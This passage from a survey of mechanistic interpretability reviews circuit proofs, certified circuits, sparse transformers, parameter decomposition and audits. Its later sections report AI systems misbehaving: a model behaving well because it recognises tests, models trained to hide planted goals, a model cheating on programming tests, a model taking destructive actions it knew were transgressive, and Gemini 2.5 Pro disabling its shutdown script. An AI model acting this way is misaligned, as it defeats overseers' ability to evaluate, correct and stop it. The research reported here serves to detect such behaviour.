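where n is the number of inputs, d_mlp the number of neurons and d_model the length of the vectors in the residual stream. They aimed for a proof whose length is proportional to d_mlp × d_model + n, which is roughly the cost of reading each weight and each input once. With 3,481 inputs, 512 neurons and vectors of 128 numbers, this would reduce about 228 million operations to about 69,000.

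They bounded the error of the numerical integration by assuming that the curve has its maximum slope at every point and that errors from different rectangles never cancel. Neither assumption is true of the actual curve, which helps explain why their proved bounds were much looser than the measured error.

A loose bound could therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right about the main mechanism but not detailed enough about the rest. A tight bound from a short proof is much better evidence, because it can't result from a lucky choice of test inputs. But it doesn't show that the explanation is complete, since the model might contain a backup mechanism that the proof doesn't rely on.

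### Certifying that a circuit matches the network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) also replace sampling with proof, but they prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network. They use neural network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no input in a continuous range makes a network produce a forbidden kind of output.

A verifier normally examines one network. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the circuit and the full network into a larger one that feeds the same image to both. They ask the verifier to prove that for every image z within a distance ε of a chosen image x,

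$$\| f_{\text{circuit}}(z) - f_{\text{network}}(z) \| \le \delta$$

where δ is the largest difference they are willing to accept. Their search starts with the full network and removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still meets this condition.

They compared this with an ordinary search that checks only sampled images. The circuits consist of neurons for the handwritten digits and of filters, which detect a pattern across an image, for the other datasets:

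| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that match across the whole range | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

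All the certified circuits match across the range because of how the search works. It is more informative that most ordinary circuits fail very close to the images used to find them, and that preventing this takes only about one to three extra parts. The ordinary search took less than a second on average.

Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the ablation. They let the activations outside the circuit take any values that the network produces on a range of inputs, rather than fixing them at zero or a mean, and required the circuit to match the network throughout. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits they had found with zero or mean ablation passed. This test is less arbitrary than choosing one replacement value, although researchers still have to choose the range of inputs.

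The guarantee covers only small changes around the chosen images. It also concerns outputs, so two conflicting descriptions of a certified circuit would receive the same certificate. Anani and colleagues point out that it differs from their own guarantee, which covers changes to the dataset used to find a circuit. The main obstacle is scale. Hadad and colleagues tested small vision models and acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art ones.

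### Proving that a circuit is as small as possible

A search that removes parts one at a time can stop too early if two unnecessary parts cancel each other out, like the constants +1 and −1 in Niels and Iván's example. Removing either one alone makes the answer wrong, so the search keeps both.

This can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a property called monotonicity. Suppose removing two parts together leaves a faithful circuit. By monotonicity, the circuit stays faithful when one of them is put back, so the search could have removed the other part on its own. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds for circuits that meet both of their guarantees, under certain conditions. One is that the range of inputs used for the ablation includes the range on which the circuit has to match the model.

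Even then, a completely different circuit might be smaller. To check, they look for blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal makes the network fail even if it keeps all its other parts. Under monotonicity, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. If the blocking sets are {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}, for example, a faithful circuit needs at least two parts, such as B and D, because no single part is in all three sets. In some of their runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit as small as the blocking sets allow, which proves that no smaller circuit could meet the same guarantees.

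## Networks trained or decomposed to have smaller circuits

If a network spreads a behaviour over hundreds of connections, no search can find a small circuit for it. Some researchers therefore train networks to use fewer connections, while others keep the network as it is and divide its weights into new parts. There is less to read in a smaller circuit, and people can run tests on it that are impossible on a large one. But an explanation of a network trained to have smaller circuits may not hold for the ordinary network that people want to understand.

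### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages spreading one concept over many entries.

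They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. The parts were single neurons, single entries of the query, key and value vectors, and single entries read from or written to the residual stream, all much smaller than attention heads. Each edge was one nonzero weight. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few parts as possible while reaching a chosen loss, and replaced the other parts with their means over the training data. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted Python code about equally well.

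The simplest published circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works like this:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP block activates two neurons. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Each neuron writes its value to its own entry in the residual stream.
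3. In layer 10, an attention head uses the entry that detects any mark as its key, and the entry that distinguishes the two kinds as its value.
4. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the position with a large key, which is the opening mark.
5. The head copies the value from there. A positive value raises the logit for a double mark, and a negative value raises the logit for a single one.

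This account leaves out 32 of the 41 edges of the two neurons, the key and query entry, and the value entry. It also simplifies by treating the query as constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query on all their training text, the loss rose by 18% as much as when they removed the head's output. They considered this small, but it suggests that the query varies usefully outside the task.

Another circuit chooses between one and two closing brackets by counting how deeply a list is nested. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.25 over 8 tokens but only 0.025 over 80, so the circuit should fail on long lists. The full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did dense models of similar ability.

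Gao and colleagues simplified this circuit by hand, removing 11 attention entries and 48 MLP neurons that seemed redundant and rescaling other parts to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition. They also chose their three worked examples for apparent simplicity, and concede that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because AI processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most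 capable dense ones.

The method is therefore useful for those models only if its explanations also apply to them. They may not, since *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, but that this isn't true of dense models.

Gao and colleagues reply that sparse and dense models do poorly at predicting the same tokens, and that the two may share circuit patterns. The failure on long lists supports this a little, although a dense model could fail on them for another reason. They also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back before every attention and MLP block. Part of the training used hybrid runs that start in one model and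 finish in the other, and penalised any departure from the dense model's output.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one entry in the sparse model from "double quotation mark" to "single quotation mark" and using the bridges to translate the change to a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to an entry that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results, which they call preliminary, show that the sparse model can help people find directions that control the dense model, but the dense model could still compute the kind of quotation mark by different steps.

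### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition splits the original network's weights into pieces instead of training a substitute network. It looks for a split in which the network needs only a few pieces to process each input.

Parameter decomposition began with two methods in 2025. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition used components that each spanned the whole network, which takes a lot of memory. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which Goodfire presented in June 2025, used small pieces of individual matrices and tested them with random ablations. Both were mainly for toy models with known mechanisms. In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues) extended the approach to a complete but small language model.

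They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece outputs u scaled by how far the input points along v. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. A second network predicts the importance g of each piece at each token, from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 has to stay fully on. If g = 0, the piece should be unnecessary, so researchers should be able to multiply it by any number from 0 to 1 without changing the output.

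Training minimises a weighted sum of five penalties:

| Penalty | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Change in output when random amounts of the unneeded pieces are on | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Change in output for the most damaging amounts that a search can find | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Total importance, the sum of gᵖ over pieces and tokens | Minimality: few pieces per input |
| Frequent use of the same piece | Simplicity |
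| Size of Δ | Parameter faithfulness: the pieces add up to the weights |

The penalties on changes in output, measured by KL divergence, rule out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition has a separate piece for each training example, which produces the right output for that example alone. Its output is perfect when all the other pieces are off, although it reveals nothing about the network. When the other pieces are partly on, they ruin the output, which the penalties detect. The penalties also preserve pieces that cancel each other out, because removing only one of them changes the output.

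The simplicity penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c G_c \log_2(1 + G_c)$$

where G is a piece's total importance over a batch of text. Suppose one piece does two unrelated jobs, each on 50 tokens. With an importance of 1 each time, its penalty is 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 666. Two separate pieces would cost 2 × 50 × log₂ 51 ≈ 567, so training favours the split. Total importance alone would be 100 either way. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that this is the best measure of simplicity, and say that the field lacks a principled one.

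### How much of the model the pieces recover

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split all its matrices except the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, of which an average token needed 205. They measured the loss with different pieces on, and found the point in the model's own training at which it had reached the same loss:

| Weights in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
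|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

By this measure, the pieces the method marks as needed leave about 88% of the training compute unexplained. Adding random amounts of the supposedly unneeded pieces lowers the loss, so those pieces must do something useful.

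A search for the most damaging mixture of unneeded pieces gives a worse result. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, while uniform guessing would give at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but argue against requiring complete robustness, because a search can add up tiny amounts of noise from idle parts of the network until they change the output. They suggest testing the ablations that people would realistically perform, and admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

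Other results are more encouraging. When the decomposition was allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000), whereas transcoders kept splitting their features as they grew. The pieces also describe attention spread over several heads. For example, one query piece and one key piece make several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while ablating most other query pieces changed it little.

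### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. In one, they switched off everything else and found that six pieces were enough, with the probability of "her" rising to 0.895. The six form two understandable paths: one carries the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other responds to the verb by making pronouns more likely.

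But with the most damaging mixture of the other pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the word but can't suppress the paths that lead to other words. When the search also required the selected pieces to withstand such mixtures, it kept 150. Even then, the probability fell to 0.443 in the worst mixture found. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only the main paths through the 150 pieces and did not try to understand the rest.

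They suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness as the six pieces, because most searches test a circuit only by ablating everything outside it at once.

The objection about altered networks applies less here. The pieces and Δ add up exactly to the original weights, and every selection of pieces is a possible setting of the same network. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as an advantage over transcoders, which replace parts of the model with a different kind of calculation. But a separate transformer selects the pieces used for each token, and nobody has explained how that transformer works. The graphs of connections between pieces show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that relates them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone.

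### Concentrating one behaviour in fewer edges

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts with an ordinary trained model and changes it only enough to shrink the circuit for one behaviour. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies them. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
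2. Cut the lowest 30%, so that they carry activations from a corrupted prompt.
3. Train the adapter until the model's predictions through the remaining edges match the original model's.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task and predictions on other text stay within set limits. Otherwise undo it and try a cut half as large.

Senthil Kumar tested this on four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's circuits for the unmodified model in 30 of the 32 combinations, by an average factor of 8.1. Running the same loop without training the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights. These examples show how much the results vary:

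| Circuit | Before condensation | After |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 61 heads | 24 heads |
| 19 smallest condensed circuits | 68 edges or more, median 416 | 13 edges or fewer |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 240 edges | 453 edges |
| Python documentation, Qwen3-0.6B | 798 edges | 1,877 edges |

A circuit with 13 edges has only 8,192 subsets, few enough for a computer to test them all. Senthil Kumar did this for the 19 smallest circuits. In 11 of them, no smaller subset could do the task, which proves that they are minimal for that model, test and ablation. Seven others had one to three unnecessary edges, and the last had 12 edges when 3 would have been enough. A circuit with 416 edges has far too many subsets to test this way.

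He also ablated every pair of edges in 48 circuits and compared the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each edge alone. The two differed for some pairs in every circuit, even those with three edges, so a short list of edges still doesn't show how they work together.

### Whether the condensed circuit describes the original

Condensation deliberately changes how the model does the task, so its circuit could be a product of the training rather than something the original model uses. Senthil Kumar replies that the adapter learns to match the original model's full predictions, not just the right answers. The condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. Its edges ranked highly in the original model, and typically all of them appeared in the larger EAP-IG circuit.

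In 10 of the 11 cases he could test, the condensed circuits were also better than equally small circuits from the original model at predicting which prompts that model gets wrong. All 11 involved subject-verb agreement or repeated sequences, so they don't show whether condensation captures the IOI errors that Wang's circuit misses.

The IOI results also suggest that condensation changed the mechanism. When Senthil Kumar swapped the signal that Wang's account assigns to the S-inhibition heads, the answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in unmodified GPT-2. The condensed circuit therefore fits the published algorithm better than GPT-2 does, perhaps because GPT-2 has other routes that condensation removed. The condensed circuit also lost three of the eight backup name movers. Senthil Kumar accordingly describes it as a sufficient part of the published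 mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

Counting edges may also overstate how much simpler the circuit is. Each node is still a whole attention head or MLP block, and the count omits the computation inside it and the changes made by the adapter. If training moves computation from the deleted connections into the remaining heads, those heads become harder to explain even though the circuit has fewer edges.

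## Which uses an incomplete explanation can support

No circuit found in a language model accounts for everything the model does, even on one narrow task. Whether this matters depends on how people want to use the explanation and whether they would notice if a missing part misled them.

| Use | How people can check the result | What a missing part can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a hypothesis | Test the hypothesis on the model | A wasted experiment |
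| Debugging a known failure | Apply the fix and see whether the failure stops | The failure continues |
| Steering an output | Compare outputs with and without the change | A weak effect, or side effects |
| Detecting a known kind of input | Count the errors on labelled examples | Missed cases, especially of unfamiliar kinds |
| Ruling out a hidden behaviour | No direct check | The behaviour stays hidden |

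### Steering a model and clearing it

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrate both ends of this table. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

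The change in behaviour was enough to show that the 0% was unreliable, even without a complete account of how the model recognises a test. The main remaining check is to subtract random directions of the same size, to see whether any equally strong intervention would have made the model behave worse.

But this result doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves at most 8% of the time. The subtraction only partly removed the problem, so the true rate could be higher, and the model could misbehave in situations the tests don't cover.

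Explaining more of a model's parts doesn't by itself rule out sabotage. Suppose researchers describe 990 of a model's 1,000 parts and find nothing related to sabotage. This is less reassuring than it would be if the other ten were a random sample, because circuit searches discard parts that have little effect on the model's output for the test prompts. A sabotage mechanism that stays off during tests has no effect on that output, so if the model has one, it is probably among the ten.

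### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect when a request to the language model Gemma 2 9B has a harmful purpose. They compared autoencoder features with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the raw activations, fitted to labelled examples. They expected a probe built from a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would have fewer chances to pick up coincidences in the training data.

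The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's safety training. The jailbreaks in the test set were different from those in the training set. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The autoencoder's best single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half of this gap.

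Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar prompts, it scored about 0.002 lower than a probe fitted to the original activations. The gap grew to between 0.04 and 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, so the information missing from the reconstruction mattered mainly there.

The linear probe was almost perfect, so no other method could have done noticeably better on this task. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that even an ideal autoencoder should beat the probe, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Still, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes similar experiences from other researchers, whose promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative for comparison.

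Autoencoders were more useful for debugging the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned up such differences between the datasets, which probably helped the linear probe too. Simpler methods might also have found these differences. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

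### Audits for planted behaviours

In an auditing game, some researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and others try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective. People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor.

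Researchers built 56 models with 14 kinds of behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent questioned a model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completions | 58.0% |
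| Automated messages written from the user's side | 53.2% |
| Automated answers with a forced beginning | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools generated many prompts and collected the responses, without using the model's activations. Tools that did use activations included autoencoders, steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Whether they helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the audited model. The activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models that had received the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

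One group of models had a bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with them. Autoencoder features about AI governance led it to ask about AI policy, and it then found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. The features were incomplete, but they suggested a question whose answers the agent could check. Supplying the opening words of many answers worked better, revealing the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

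The same agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder had features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and it missed the cheating.

At these success rates, a clean audit proves little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls only to 30% if the audit detects 58% of hidden behaviours, and to 44% if it detects 22%, the average across tools for the hardest group of models. Real hidden behaviours may be harder to find than planted ones, because the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model.

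### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested similar tools on behaviours that arose naturally. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original parameter names had therefore caused the error.

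They ran many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved it by at most 15. The agent saw the conversation and could make up to five queries to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

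None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two main models studied, and the result was the same with agents from three different companies. The tools usually detected both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because an agent that can change the model could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies to tools that read activations. A circuit tested by ablation contains causal information that these tools lacked, but we don't yet know whether it would help with such predictions.

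### Internal evidence in system cards

AI developers publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested the model. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. By the April card for Opus 4.7, it treated monitoring activations for signs of deception and similar problems as an established procedure.

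Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The behaviour had already revealed the problem, but the internal evidence helps to diagnose it, because a developer would respond differently to a model that misunderstood its instructions. However, the diagnosis depends on what the relevant activations represent. If they respond to any mention of rules, for instance, they are weak evidence that the model recognised a violation.

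Internal evidence seems to carry less weight in the overall verdicts. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its risk assessment by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty because of the models' behavior in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

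*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's conclusions are stronger than its methods justify. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write out, and the card may underestimate how often the model recognises that it is being tested. The AI evaluators came mostly from the same model family, so their agreement could reflect shared assumptions. Evidence from the model's internals could help with the first two problems, as it did for Sonnet 4.5.

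### The case for deep understanding

Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have argued for a higher standard than this. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wanted accounts of circuits precise enough to predict what an edit to the weights would do. Amodei gave further reasons in an April 2025 essay. The law requires some decisions to be explainable, which keeps opaque models from making them. Models also find patterns in DNA and proteins that give biologists no insight unless someone can interpret them. Finally, opacity makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient.

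The main safety argument for interpretability is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could produce whatever outputs its developers want, but faking the computation behind them would be much harder. Nanda once accepted this argument but rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks its supporters hold behavioural tests to a higher standard than interpretability, which also misses things and has no known right answers to check against. Finding no deception doesn't prove there is none, and he asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

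Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. Suppose a test of a model's internals and a test of its behaviour each miss 20% of deceptive models. Only 4% get past both tests if the misses are independent, but using both is no better than using one if they miss the same models.

In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, including any mechanism for deception. Nanda replied that the part people think they understand could also be dangerous, because feature labels are inexact and heuristics that make sense individually might combine in ways nobody expected. Another participant pointed out that existing explanations cover at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they try to explain.

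Another reader offered a different argument for internal evidence. Behavioural methods may look good because researchers test them on models that haven't been trained very hard to seem friendly. Commercial models get much more of this training, so their outputs may be less trustworthy than their activations. A third participant replied that AI control research already assumes outputs are untrustworthy and relies instead on what a model cannot do.

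### The pragmatic programme and its critics

In December 2025, Nanda announced that DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team would instead choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest methods first. It had spent much of 2024 reducing autoencoders' reconstruction error without learning whether this made them more useful. It had learned much more by comparing autoencoders with probes.

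The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

Critics worry about what this approach would exclude. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen downstream metric improves. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. It also warns that a task can mislead. For example, a lie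 detector that catches only explicit admissions might do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team also allows tasks that test understanding itself, such as predicting the result of a new experiment.

How much this disagreement matters depends on how the explanation is used. For steering or debugging, people want a good result on the task. Success on tasks can't show that a model has no hidden behaviour, but the ambitious programme hasn't yet reached the level of understanding needed to show that either.

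In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that any explanation of a large model short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out the unusual cases, where risks often arise, because the model's weights fill terabytes. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also describe a decade of interpretability methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed. They prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use these to control traits such as honesty.

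*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes that interpretability has produced little. It cites an image classifier that researchers improved in 2013 using a new interpretability method, and later language model designs that the discovery of induction heads led to. These examples show that interpretability can be useful, but they don't resolve the argument about unusual cases. That argument is strongest against claims to have explained a whole model. A description of one circuit can be short because it covers one behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred alternative has the same limit, since a direction that makes a model more honest on the tested prompts may not do so on others.

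By 2026, Nanda had already told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. But that year, Cammarata's essay on neurons and Goodfire's work on splitting up weights revived the search for better basic parts. In August, results from Karvonen and colleagues weakened the case for some of the pragmatic programme's own tools.

### A checklist for judging a circuit claim

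1. Use: What will people do with the explanation, and would the outcome reveal a mistake? If the aim is to rule something out, a high score is not enough.
2. Score: What is the figure a percentage of, what counts as zero, and which ablation produced it?
3. Omissions: Did the researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and the model, and does the circuit reproduce the model's errors?
4. Rivals: Did they look for different circuits and different algorithms that fit equally well, and compare the circuit with simpler methods for the same use?
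5. Inputs: Which prompts did they use to find the circuit and which to test it, and do these include the situations in which people will rely on it?
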